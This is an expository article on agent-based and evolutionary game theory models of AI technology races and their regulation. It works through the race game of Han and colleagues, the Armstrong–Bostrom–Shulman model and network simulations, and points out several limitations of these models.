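# Agent-based simulation of technology races and their regulation on different networks

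## Technology races, regulation and simulated agents

A technology race is a contest in which several developers work towards the same goal and the first to reach it takes most of the reward. Patent races are the standard example, and firms developing new drugs can face the same situation. Since 2013, a handful of researchers have built mathematical models and computer simulations of such races, usually with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. They want to know when competition leads developers to work unsafely and when regulation would improve the outcome.

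Firms in a technology race are tempted to skip safety tests because doing so saves time. Suppose that two firms each have a hundred development steps to complete, and that a firm which skips its tests moves 50% faster than one which runs them. The careless firm finishes when its careful rival has done about 67 steps, and it wins the prize unless something has gone wrong. The careful firm can foresee this. If it skips its tests too, it draws level and the two firms share the prize, as they would have done had both been careful. They get it sooner, but now both products may fail. Whether they are worse off than two careful firms depends on how large the risk is compared with the time saved, and much of the modelling depends on that comparison. When they are worse off, they face what economists call a collective-action problem, in which each firm makes the choice that suits it best but the combined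 result is one that neither wanted.

A race may not have to be real to affect how developers behave. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), a central article in this line of work by the computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors, invokes the Thomas theorem in its abstract. This principle from sociology holds that a belief can become real through its consequences. By this principle, developers who think they are in a race will behave as if they were.

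Competition can also encourage safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how catastrophic failures might come about, treats racing as a possible collective-action problem but lists liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems among the things that can alter the outcome. Buyers also have some influence, as concerns about safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which participants can revise their scores after reading one another's comments. Comments from its 272 experts range from a prediction that market forces will push firms to release models they know to be harmful to a suggestion that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent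 of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash. A model of a race therefore has to allow for the possibility that developers suffer consequences for being careless.

### The regulator's problem

A rule that forces developers to take precautions can prevent harm, but it can also stop useful work that was never very dangerous. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports the concern that strict regulation makes it hard for start-ups to compete and leaves the market to a few big players. A regulator would therefore like to know beforehand which technologies are dangerous enough to regulate.

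The best-known account of why new technologies are hard to regulate is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. While a technology is young, society can still steer it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" because people have built their habits, investments and political interests around the technology. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge also proposed ways out of the dilemma, such as keeping several technical options open so that society doesn't come to depend on any one of them.

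History has been less bleak than the dilemma, taken literally, would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews four decades of experience and finds that governments managed many risks rather well. Often the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar. An unfamiliar engine, for example, still emits pollutants whose chemistry regulators understand. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the worst accidents are rare and have tangled causes, so the risks were harder to understand than to control. Engineers could build in several layers of protection, and the risk was confined to a limited number of facilities with competent operators whom inspectors could find. The article's hard cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined, a description that seems to fit AI.

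The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, calls the same problem in current policy an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

In *To regulate or not*, the preprint of the 2020 article, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) give the Collingridge dilemma as their reason for building a model. They argue that data on the race do not exist yet, so a model has to show what could happen under which conditions. This argument for modelling is fair but limited, because a model can only work out what follows from a given level of risk, and Collingridge thought a regulator would not know that level.

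### Agents, imitation and networks

The models draw on three ideas that have nothing to do with AI in particular.

An agent-based simulation is a computer model that follows each actor separately and lets the overall outcome arise from their interactions. In a traffic simulation, for example, a programmer might give each driver simple rules, such as keeping a certain distance and braking when the car in front brakes, and put a few hundred drivers on a road. Once the road is crowded enough, jams form and drift backwards through the traffic, although the programmer wrote no rule for jams. In a simulated technology race, the agents are developers, and the outcome of interest is the share who work unsafely after the population has settled down.

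The agents change their behaviour according to a rule from evolutionary game theory. The theory dates from 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price used it to analyse contests between animals. Classical game theory studies what a perfectly rational player would choose, while evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread through a population, assuming that successful ones spread faster. Strategies spread through offspring among animals and through copying among people and firms. For example, if one café owner stays open until midnight and takes more money, the owners next door notice and soon stay open late too. The late hours then earn each of them less, since customers have more places to go. Because a strategy's success depends on how many others have adopted it, a researcher has to follow the population through time and cannot just rank the strategies once.

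The simulated developers make decisions as simply as the café owners in this story, who compare their takings with a neighbour's and sometimes copy the neighbour, without forecasting anything.

A network is a set of nodes, some of which are linked. In an airline map, the airports are nodes and the direct flights are links. A node's degree is its number of links, and a node with very many links is a hub. A regional airfield with flights to two cities has degree two, while Frankfurt or Atlanta is a hub. If every airport had a direct flight to every other, they would all have the same degree and there would be no hubs. Modellers call a population well-mixed when everyone interacts with everyone else in this way.

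In the race models, each node is a developer. A link between two developers means that they compete and that each can see how the other is doing and may copy it. A hub, which has many links, therefore takes part in many races at once, and many other developers can imitate it. These are two separate advantages, but a hub in the simulations always has both.

### From one race to a network of races

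This line of work starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Its analysis is a short piece of algebra, without simulated agents.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds, and failure is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning.

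Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the state in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(e·n), or complete safety if that is 1 or more. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions has a slightly better chance of winning, which matters more to it the greater the enmity. The added risk from its own system affects it only if it wins, because a losing team never switches its system on. Each of n equal teams wins one time in n, so the more rivals a team has, the less this risk deters it from cutting precautions.

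When enmity is at its maximum of 1 and μ is also 1, so that differences in capability can be as large as the whole range of precautions, the formula gives a probability of disaster of 1/2 for two teams and 4/5 for five. If every team knows its own capability, or all teams know everyone's, the probability rises to 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues mostly advise building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

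The model leaves out time. Each team chooses once and finds its best reply without error. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that a dynamic process could replace the immediate move to equilibrium, and Han and colleagues built a model of roughly that kind. In each round of their race, a developer either follows safety precautions, at a cost, or skips them and moves faster. A developer that skips them may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. It may also be found out and earn nothing from that round. The developers belong to a population whose members copy one another's strategies, as the café owners do.

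Their main addition is the length of the race. When the prize is close, speed is worth so much that unsafe developers can take over the population even though all would earn more if all were safe. When the prize is far away, safe developers can, under some conditions, take over even though all would earn more if all took risks, and a regulator would then do better to encourage risk than to suppress it. "Better" here means higher average earnings for the developers, which is a narrower measure than the good of society. In an article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) concluded that a single rule for all AI races, short and long, would produce results far from ideal, and that the races due to end soonest most need regulation.

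All of this takes place in a well-mixed population, where every developer competes with every other on the same footing. This simplifies the mathematics but describes an industry poorly. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) point out that some companies compete in many markets and others in one or two. They kept the race game of Han and colleagues, reduced the strategies to always safe or always unsafe, and placed the developers on networks of different shapes. The work first appeared as a preprint in 2020, and Scientific Reports published it in 2022.

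Earlier simulations gave some reason to expect that the shape of the network would matter, since they had shown that certain networks help cooperation, fairness and trust to spread. In those games the desirable behaviour is always the same, but in the race it is sometimes safety and sometimes speed, depending on the risk and on how long the race lasts. A network that always favoured safety would therefore help in some races and hinder in others.

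Who competes with whom may matter for regulation. In a well-mixed population, all developers occupy the same position, so a regulator has no reason to begin with one rather than another. When a few developers have far more rivals than the rest, a rule that looked necessary in the well-mixed model might be unnecessary, or a regulator might achieve most of what it wants by regulating only these hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues defend a version of both claims based on their simulated networks, but grant that nobody can be sure what the real network of AI developers looks like.

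## The race game and when regulation would improve the outcome

In the race game of Han and colleagues, two developers must each complete W development steps. A developer that takes precautions in a round (SAFE) pays c and advances one step. One that skips them (UNSAFE) pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. A developer that always plays SAFE needs W rounds to finish, while one that always plays UNSAFE needs only W/s.

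In each round, the two developers sell intermediate products to a market worth b, which they divide in proportion to their speed. The first to complete the last step wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together.

In each round, an unsafe developer is found out with probability p_fo. Customers then refuse its product, and its rival takes the whole market unless the rival has also been found out. Han and colleagues treat this as a simple form of regulation. A developer that has played UNSAFE in every round also has a probability p_r of losing everything, including the prize, in a disaster. The probability is p_r/2 if it has played UNSAFE in half of the rounds.

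*Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) describes a version of the race with no fixed length. The race may end after any round with a constant probability, and W is the average number of rounds.

### Payoffs in one round

These rules give each developer the following payoff per round, before the prize and the risk of disaster come in.

| Own action | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
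| SAFE | π_SS = b/2 − c | π_SU = −c + (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b |
| UNSAFE | π_US = (1 − p_fo)·s·b/(s + 1) | π_UU = (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 |

Two safe developers split the market, and each pays for its precautions. A safe developer with an unsafe rival gets the slower firm's share, b/(s + 1), if the rival is not found out, and the whole market if it is. If both are unsafe, each earns b/2 when neither is found out and b when only the other is. Each unsafe developer's expected payoff is therefore (1 − p_fo)²·b/2 + (1 − p_fo)·p_fo·b, which simplifies to the entry in the table.

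With c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.5, the four payoffs are π_SS = 1, π_SU = 1.8, π_US = 1.2 and π_UU = 1.5. UNSAFE earns slightly more than SAFE against a safe rival, but SAFE earns more against an unsafe one, because half the time the rival is found out and the safe developer gets all the customers. So without a prize, these developers would have no strong reason to choose UNSAFE.

### Payoffs over the whole race

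Suppose each developer keeps to one strategy for the whole race, either always safe (AS) or always unsafe (AU). Han and colleagues measure success by the average payoff per round, so they divide the prize by the number of rounds it took to win.

| Own strategy | Rival plays AS | Rival plays AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | B/(2W) + π_SS | π_SU |
| AU | (1 − p_r)·(sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r)·(sB/(2W) + π_UU) |

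An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins all of B in W/s rounds, an average of sB/W per round. Two unsafe developers also finish in W/s rounds but split B, so each gets sB/(2W) per round. The factor 1 − p_r is the probability that an unsafe developer keeps its earnings.

With B = 10,000, W = 100, p_r = 0.5 and the other values as before, two safe developers each receive 5,000 over 100 rounds, or 50 per round, plus 1 per round from the market, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer that beats a safe one collects 10,000 in about 67 rounds, or 150 per round, plus 1.2 from the market, and an even chance of disaster halves this total to 75.6. The same calculation for two unsafe developers gives each of them half of 76.5, or 38.25.

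| Own strategy | Rival plays AS | Rival plays AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | 51 | 1.8 |
| AU | 75.6 | 38.25 |

A developer earns more by playing UNSAFE whatever its rival does. It earns 75.6 instead of 51 against a SAFE rival, and 38.25 instead of 1.8 against an UNSAFE one. But if both developers follow this reasoning, each earns 38.25, a quarter less than the 51 each would earn if both played SAFE. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a regulator who made both developers play SAFE would increase both their payoffs.

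### Short races

Whether the developers are in such a dilemma depends on the numbers, and Han and colleagues work out where it begins and ends. They start with the early regime, in which the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than b. In the example it is 100 against 4. The market earnings and the cost of safety are then too small to matter, and dropping them leaves only the prize, the speed and the risk. In units of B/(2W), which is what a safe developer earns against another safe one, the payoffs become:

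| Own strategy | Rival plays AS | Rival plays AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | 1 | 0 |
| AU | 2s·(1 − p_r) | s·(1 − p_r) |

Players earn more when everyone plays safe than when everyone takes risks if 1 > s·(1 − p_r), which means p_r > 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33. Below it, the gain from saving time exceeds the loss from occasional disasters.

Because the developers copy whoever is doing better, which strategy spreads depends on how each fares against a mixture of opponents. The usual criterion is risk-dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more than the other when half the opponents play each. In a large population, a lone newcomer playing the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to convert everyone else than a lone newcomer playing the other strategy is to convert a population playing the risk-dominant one. Here AS earns a total of 1 + 0 against the two kinds of opponent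 and AU earns 3s·(1 − p_r), so AS is risk-dominant if p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), which is about 0.78 when s = 1.5.

The two thresholds divide short races into three zones. When p_r is above 0.78, safety is best for all and developers adopt it, so Han and colleagues call this the compliance zone (zone I). The dilemma zone (II) lies between 0.33 and 0.78, where safety would be best for all but the unsafe strategy spreads. The innovation zone (III) lies below 0.33, where risk-taking is best for all and developers choose it. A rule that enforces safety raises average earnings in the dilemma zone, lowers them in the innovation zone and makes no difference in the compliance zone. When Han and colleagues computed the long-run shares of the strategies with s = 1.5, unsafe developers dominated at p_r = 0.6 and safe ones at p_r = 0.9, consistent with the thresholds.

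A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds and brings them closer together, since the distance between them is 2/(3s). If unsafe developers are three times as fast as safe ones, the dilemma zone runs only from 0.67 to 0.89. Most of the range it loses becomes part of the innovation zone. So in this model, regulators should often leave a technology alone when cutting corners saves a great deal of time.

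That conclusion depends heavily on averaging payoffs per round. In the example, two safe developers each earn 5,100 over the whole race. Two unsafe developers each earn the same if nothing goes wrong, but they finish a third sooner. If payoffs were totalled instead, any risk would make the unsafe developers worse off, and short races would have no innovation zone. Averaging makes sense if a developer can start on something equally profitable as soon as it finishes, but it makes much less sense if there is only one prize.

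The dilemma zone also contains two different games. Being unsafe is the best reply to a safe rival only if 2s·(1 − p_r) > 1, or p_r < 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 in the example. Between 0.33 and 0.67 the developers face the prisoner's dilemma described above. Above 0.67 each developer's best reply is to match its rival, safe or unsafe, so the race becomes a coordination game. The distinction should matter to a regulator because developers in a prisoner's dilemma go back to cutting corners as soon as enforcement stops. In a coordination game, a developer that knows its rivals are safe has no reason to deviate, so it might be enough to get everyone to change at the same time.

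The coordination game continues past p_r = 0.78. At p_r = 0.9, deep in the compliance zone, two unsafe developers earn 7.65 each, and one that turned safe on its own would earn 1.8. In the simplified game it would earn nothing, however high the risk. With market earnings included, turning safe alone earns more than staying unsafe only when p_r is above about 0.98. An industry in which everyone is unsafe can therefore stay that way for some time, although all of its members would earn nearly seven times as much if they changed together. The simulated developers escape this state because they occasionally try a strategy at random or imitate one by mistake. Han and colleagues say that regulation has no effect in this zone, but they allow that some encouragement may help when developers are slow to imitate what works. I expect that exception to matter a good deal for real firms, because few of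 them would risk losing their main market on a random experiment.

### Long races

In the late regime, the race is so long that B/W is far smaller than b. With W = 1,000,000, the prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 per round, so developers depend on what they sell during the race. Speed matters only because it brings a larger share of the market. The cost of safety and the chance of exposure, which hardly matter in short races, decide the outcome.

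Dropping the prize from the payoffs leaves π_SS for two safe developers and (1 − p_r)·π_UU for two unsafe ones. Safety is therefore best for all if

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b·(1 − p_fo²)).

AS is risk-dominant if π_SS + π_SU > (1 − p_r)·(π_US + π_UU), which Han and colleagues write out as

p_r > [4c(1 + s) − b(2 + p_fo² + (p_fo² + 4p_fo − 2)s)] / [b(1 − p_fo)(1 + p_fo + (3 + p_fo)s)].

In the network study, Cimpeanu and colleagues print both of these conditions with "<" instead of ">", in the preprint and in the journal, although they correctly describe safety as preferable above the lines in their charts. Their formula for risk-dominance, [4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)] / [b(1 + 3s)], is the longer expression with p_fo = 0, so it holds only if nobody ever discovers unsafe conduct.

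The dilemma in a long race can run backwards, with developers choosing safety when all of them would earn more by taking risks. Keep c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.5, but let W be 1,000,000 and p_r only 0.2:

| Own strategy | Rival plays AS | Rival plays AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | 1.005 | 1.800 |
| AU | 0.972 | 1.206 |

Safety is now the better choice against either kind of rival, yet two unsafe developers together earn a fifth more than two safe ones. When a developer is found to be unsafe, its customers go to its rival, so two unsafe developers lose the market only when both are exposed in the same round. This happens a quarter of the time and reduces their average combined earnings from 4 to 3. Disasters take a fifth of that, leaving 2.4. Two safe developers keep the whole 4 but spend 2 on precautions, leaving 2. Each developer still has a reason to be safe, because a safe developer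 with an unsafe rival gets the entire market in half of the rounds on average.

At these values, the late dilemma zone, a mirror-image prisoner's dilemma, covers risks between 0.17 and 0.33. Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would raise average earnings in this zone. Below 0.17, a developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival.

However, the direction of the dilemma depends on monitoring. With p_fo = 0, safety is best for everyone above 0.50, but AS is risk-dominant only above 0.64, so between those values the unsafe strategy spreads when it shouldn't, as in a short race. With only AS and AU in the population, the reversal begins when p_fo reaches about 0.18. Cimpeanu and colleagues use such a population but describe the late dilemma only as too little risk-taking.

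The length of the race alone can change whether regulation would improve the outcome. With p_fo = 0.5 and the other values of the example, the level of risk above which safety is best for all happens to be 0.33 for every W. A technology with p_r = 0.5 is then in the dilemma zone if the race takes 100 steps and in the compliance zone if it takes a million.

### Developers that respond to their rivals

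Real developers can watch each other, so Han and colleagues include a third strategy, conditionally safe (CS). A CS developer plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Similar strategies are good at sustaining cooperation in other repeated games because they reward cooperation and punish defection.

In short races CS makes almost no difference. Against an unsafe rival it falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so the rival wins the whole prize. In the worked example CS earns 1.5 per round against AU, less than the 1.8 that AS earns. Its threshold for risk-dominance is the same as that of AS, 1 − 1/(3s).

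This result is fragile. The payoff formula treats progress as continuous, so a developer half a step behind loses the whole prize. If progress is counted in whole rounds, an unsafe developer in the example has covered 99 steps after 66 rounds and finishes in round 67, but a CS developer reaches exactly 100 steps in the same round. Under the game's rules, they should then split the prize. If they did, and if CS bore the risk of its own unsafe rounds, CS would be risk-dominant almost wherever safety is best for all, and the dilemma zone would nearly disappear.

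In long races, where a slow first round costs next to nothing, CS matters much more. It is risk-dominant against AU if

p_r > 1/2 − (b − 2c) / (2b·(1 − p_fo²)),

which is exactly half the level of risk at which safety becomes best for all. The thresholds for c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5 are:

| p_fo | Safety best for all above | AS risk-dominant above | CS risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
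| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | any risk | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | any risk | any risk | any risk |

When monitoring is weak, CS resists unsafe rivals at much lower risks than AS does, because it soon stops taking precautions that its rival ignores. When monitoring is strong, AS does better because it gains the customers of exposed rivals, while a CS developer that has turned unsafe can itself be exposed. The advantage shifts from CS to AS at a p_fo of just under 0.4.

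CS succeeds partly because its payoff against an unsafe rival leaves out the factor 1 − p_r for the risk of disaster, even though it plays UNSAFE in every round but the first. Cimpeanu and colleagues tie the probability of disaster to the winning team's conduct, which would explain the omission, since CS loses to AU. When Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they likewise applied the setback only to participants who won or tied. But a firm that sells unsafe products in a race lasting a million rounds can surely have an accident without winning. If CS bore the same risk as AU, its threshold would equal the level at which safety is best for all, and the reversed dilemma between CS and AU would disappear.

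### More developers and wider harm

Han and colleagues report that their results hold when more than two developers race and when a disaster harms others besides the developer that caused it. The same zones appear in both cases, though their sizes sometimes change.

With N developers in a short race, safety is still best for all when the risk is above 1 − 1/s, because the prize is split N ways whether everyone is safe or everyone is unsafe. The threshold for risk-dominance rises to 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For s = 1.5, it is 0.78 with two developers and 0.94 with five. It rises because a single unsafe developer can deprive all the safe ones of the prize, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. As N grows, the dilemma zone expands to take over the compliance zone, and for s = 1.5 a regulator has reason to intervene at almost any risk above 0.33.

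In long races, adding developers widens the range of risks over which the reversed dilemma occurs. Every safe developer pays c, but the market stays at b however many firms share it, so the cost of universal safety rises relative to revenue. With b = 6, c = 1 and no monitoring, safety is best for all above a risk of 0.33 for two developers and above 0.83 for five. Once N·c exceeds b, an all-safe industry loses money in every round. Much of this effect comes from holding the market fixed, and it would be weaker if new firms brought new customers.

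To study wider harm, Han and colleagues let a disaster destroy a fraction γ of the safe rival's earnings as well. In short races neither threshold moves, because a safe developer racing against an unsafe one has little to lose. In the worked example, γ = 1 cuts the safe developer's payoff from 1.8 to 0.9, while the payoffs that determine the thresholds are 38 and above. In long races the loss is large enough to discourage developers from being safe. The unsafe strategy spreads at higher risks than before, the reversed dilemma shrinks, and average earnings rise. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement that reduces the need for regulation, which is an odd conclusion because the disasters also harm developers that acted safely.

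The paper's version of shared harm also leaves out the damage that one unsafe developer does to another. If two unsafe developers have accidents independently and either accident ruins both, each keeps its earnings with probability (1 − p_r)² instead of 1 − p_r. In a short race, safety is then best for all when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/√s. With s = 1.5, this lowers the threshold from 0.33 to 0.18, so the claim that shared harm makes no difference to short races holds only for the kind of shared harm in the paper's model.

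In another variation, a developer whose unsafe conduct is discovered also loses its market for many later rounds. The results for short races are again the same, because the penalty doesn't affect the prize. In long races, the penalty has the same effect as discovering every unsafe act immediately.

### What "best for all" counts

Here "all" means only the developers, so Han and colleagues draw the boundary of the innovation zone by comparing the average payoff in a population of safe developers with that in a population of unsafe ones. The payoff includes sales, the prize, the cost of precautions and the developer's own losses in a disaster. It excludes effects on people who buy the product or live near the accident. A developer can lose no more than it has earned, so a disaster that kills thousands counts the same as one that bankrupts a single firm.

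To estimate the effect of this omission, suppose that each disaster costs outsiders ten times as much as it costs the developer responsible. Universal risk-taking in a short race is then worth s·(1 − p_r) − 10·s·p_r, and safety is collectively best when p_r exceeds (1 − 1/s)/11. With s = 1.5, this threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.03. The developers' own incentives don't change, so nearly all of the innovation zone becomes dilemma zone, and a regulator who had been told not to intervene there would have good reason to do so.

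Some omissions work in the other direction. The model leaves out the benefit to patients of getting a new drug a year early, and counting it would widen the range over which risk-taking is best for all. Han and colleagues also mention that public trust may suffer when unsafe conduct comes to light, which could lengthen the race for everyone, but W in their model stays the same whatever the developers do.

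The advice to encourage risk in long races is especially sensitive to harm outside the industry, because developers gain little from following it. In the example with p_r = 0.2, a pair of unsafe developers earns 2.4 per round and a pair of safe ones earns 2. If outsiders lose only two-thirds as much from disasters as the developers do, their losses cancel that gain.

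## What can be solved on paper and what has to be simulated

The boundaries between the compliance, dilemma and innovation zones can be worked out with simple algebra. Cimpeanu and colleagues ran 250 simulations for every data point to study the same questions on scale-free networks, in which a few hubs hold a large share of the links. Simulation was hard to avoid because predicting the next step of a network takes far more information than predicting the next step of a well-mixed population.

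### Counting players

In a well-mixed population, developers with the same strategy face the same competition and earn the same payoff, so you can predict what happens next from the number of developers playing each strategy. When 100 developers choose between always safe (AS) and always unsafe (AU), there are 101 possible states, from 0 unsafe developers to 100.

Han and colleagues use this to calculate the probability of every possible change. Suppose that i developers out of Z play strategy A and the others play B, and let Π_AB be the payoff of A against B. The average payoffs are then

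P_A(i) = [(i − 1)·Π_AA + (Z − i)·Π_AB] / (Z − 1)

P_B(i) = [i·Π_BA + (Z − i − 1)·Π_BB] / (Z − 1)

The subtracted ones are there because no developer competes with itself. At each step, one developer compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The number of A players therefore rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. The probabilities of a rise (T⁺) and a fall (T⁻) are

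T⁺(i) = (i/Z)·((Z − i)/Z) / (1 + e^(−β[P_A(i) − P_B(i)]))

T⁻(i) = (i/Z)·((Z − i)/Z) / (1 + e^(+β[P_A(i) − P_B(i)]))

The first two factors give the chance that the developer and its model play different strategies. The rest is the chance of copying, and the selection intensity β sets how much payoffs affect it. Dividing the second formula by the first gives the ratio r_i = e^(−β[P_A(i) − P_B(i)]), which is below 1 whenever A earns more than B.

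The fixation probability is the chance that a single A player in a population of B players ends up converting everyone. It depends only on these ratios:

ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂···r_(Z−1))

If payoffs make no difference, every ratio is 1 and ρ is 1/Z, so each developer has the same chance of having its strategy spread to everyone.

Four developers are enough for an example. Take the short race worked out earlier, with p_r = 0.5, where two safe developers earn 51 each, two unsafe ones earn 38.25 each, and an unsafe developer earns 75.6 against a safe rival's 1.8. With β = 0.01, the ratios are:

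| Unsafe developers | Unsafe payoff | Safe payoff | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.6 | 34.6 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 63.15 | 18.2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 1.8 | 0.61 |

A lone unsafe developer takes over with probability 1/(1 + 0.66 + 0.42 + 0.26), or 0.426. The same calculation in reverse gives a probability of 0.111 for a lone safe developer. By chance alone, either would take over with probability 0.25.

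Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. If they do this rarely enough, each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the population is uniform nearly all the time. The calculation therefore needs only two states, all safe and all unsafe. The population leaves the safe state at a rate proportional to 0.426 and the unsafe state at a rate proportional to 0.111, so in the long run it spends 0.426/(0.426 + 0.111), or 79%, of its time in the unsafe state. These long-run shares of time are called the stationary distribution, which Han and colleagues used to determine which strategy dominates.

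The same method works for more strategies. With the conditionally safe strategy (CS) included, 100 developers have 5,151 possible states, but only three are uniform. In the example with four developers, adding CS reduces the unsafe share from 79% to 66%, although CS does no better against unsafe rivals than AS. The share falls because random experiments can now introduce two safe strategies instead of one. This side effect matters when comparing models with different lists of strategies.

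The result also depends on β, which sets how closely the developers attend to payoffs. Han and colleagues mostly set it to 0.1. At that value, the lone unsafe developer in the example takes over with probability 0.98, while the lone safe one takes over about once in 730,000 attempts.

Fixation probabilities explain why risk-dominance decides which strategy spreads. Dividing A's chance of taking over from B by B's chance of taking over from A gives e^(βS), where S is A's lead in payoff added up over all the mixed states. The sum comes to

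S = (Z/2)·(Π_AA + Π_AB − Π_BA − Π_BB) − (Π_AA − Π_BB)

Only the first term grows with the population, so in a large population S is positive when Π_AA + Π_AB is greater than Π_BA + Π_BB, meaning that A risk-dominates B. A higher β makes the outcome more lopsided but cannot reverse it, so the zone boundaries are the same for every selection intensity above zero.

### Why counting fails on a network

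When the four developers are on a star, one hub is linked to the other three, which have no links between them. A developer's success is now the sum of its payoffs from the races with its neighbours. If only the hub is unsafe, it earns 3 × 75.6 = 226.8 while its neighbours earn 1.8 each, so they are likely to copy it. If only one of the outer developers is unsafe, it earns 75.6 while the hub earns 51 + 51 + 1.8 = 103.8, so the unsafe developer is likely to copy the hub. Both cases start with one unsafe developer, but the population tends to move in opposite directions.

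A complete description therefore has to record what each developer plays. For 100 developers, this means 2^100 possible states, or about 1.3 × 10^30, instead of the 101 needed to record only how many play each strategy. Cimpeanu and colleagues used scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, which have about 10^301 possible states. No computer could store that many states or solve an equation for each.

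Symmetry sometimes reduces the number of states. The three outer developers on the star are interchangeable, so the star has eight distinct states instead of 16. But the large scale-free networks in the simulations grow at random and have too little symmetry to make the calculation manageable.

### Partial solutions

A pair approximation is one way to avoid listing all 2^100 states. It tracks the share of safe developers and the shares of links that join two safe developers, two unsafe ones, or one of each. This takes only two or three equations, but it loses some accuracy because it ignores any larger pattern.

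The method is simplest under weak selection, when payoffs only slightly influence copying. On a square lattice, where each developer has four neighbours, even random copying produces clusters, because a developer matches the neighbour it has just copied. If half the developers are safe, the pair equations balance when a safe developer with an unsafe neighbour has, on average, two safe developers among its other three neighbours, and the unsafe neighbour has one among its other three. Including each other, both developers then face two safe and two unsafe rivals on average.

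Risk-dominance is defined by how strategies perform against an even mix of opponents. On this argument, the lattice should have the same boundary as a well-mixed population, although safe developers cluster together. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that lattices barely moved the boundaries. The argument cannot fully explain their finding, because selection in their simulations was strong and the argument does not account for the short loops in a square lattice.

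The best-known result from this kind of analysis is that, under weak selection on a large network, cooperation spreads if b/c > k. Here b and c are the benefit and cost of cooperation, not the market and the safety cost in the race game, and k is the degree, the number of neighbours each player has. For each neighbour, a cooperator loses c and the neighbour gains b. Cooperation therefore spreads more easily when players have few neighbours.

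The rule does not apply to technology races because it assumes that players give up their strategy at random, however well they are doing, and then choose among their neighbours' strategies according to success. The simulated developers instead compare themselves with one neighbour. By the argument about even mixes, a cooperator on the lattice then earns 2b − 4c and the defector next to it earns 2b, so the cooperator always earns less, whatever the ratio of b to c.

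When selection is weak, meaning that payoffs hardly matter, exact results exist for any network, including scale-free ones. Strategies then pass from one player to another much as surnames pass down through families. Two players must have the same strategy if both strategies trace back to the same source. Mathematicians can therefore calculate how similar neighbours will be from the average time it takes to trace each pair of players back to a common source. This requires solving one linear equation per pair, or 499,500 for a network of 1,000 players, which a computer can handle.

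Selection in the race simulations is too strong for weak-selection analysis. Cimpeanu and colleagues set β to 1. On the lattice with an even mix, a safe developer in the example earns 105.6 from its four races and an unsafe one earns 227.7, a gap of 122. Weak-selection analysis approximates the probability of copying another developer as 1/2 plus β/4 times that developer's lead. For an unsafe developer looking at a safe one, this gives about −30, although a probability can't be negative and the actual value is about 10^−53. For the approximation to work in this example, β would have to be a thousandth or less, and hubs would need an even smaller value because they have many links.

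Pair approximations don't require weak selection, but they are hard to apply to scale-free networks for other reasons. A developer with two links behaves differently from one with 60, so the equations must treat each degree separately and each combination of degrees as a separate kind of pair. The method also assumes that a developer's neighbours aren't linked to one another. This assumption fails in half of the scale-free networks in the study, which were built to contain many triangles of linked developers.

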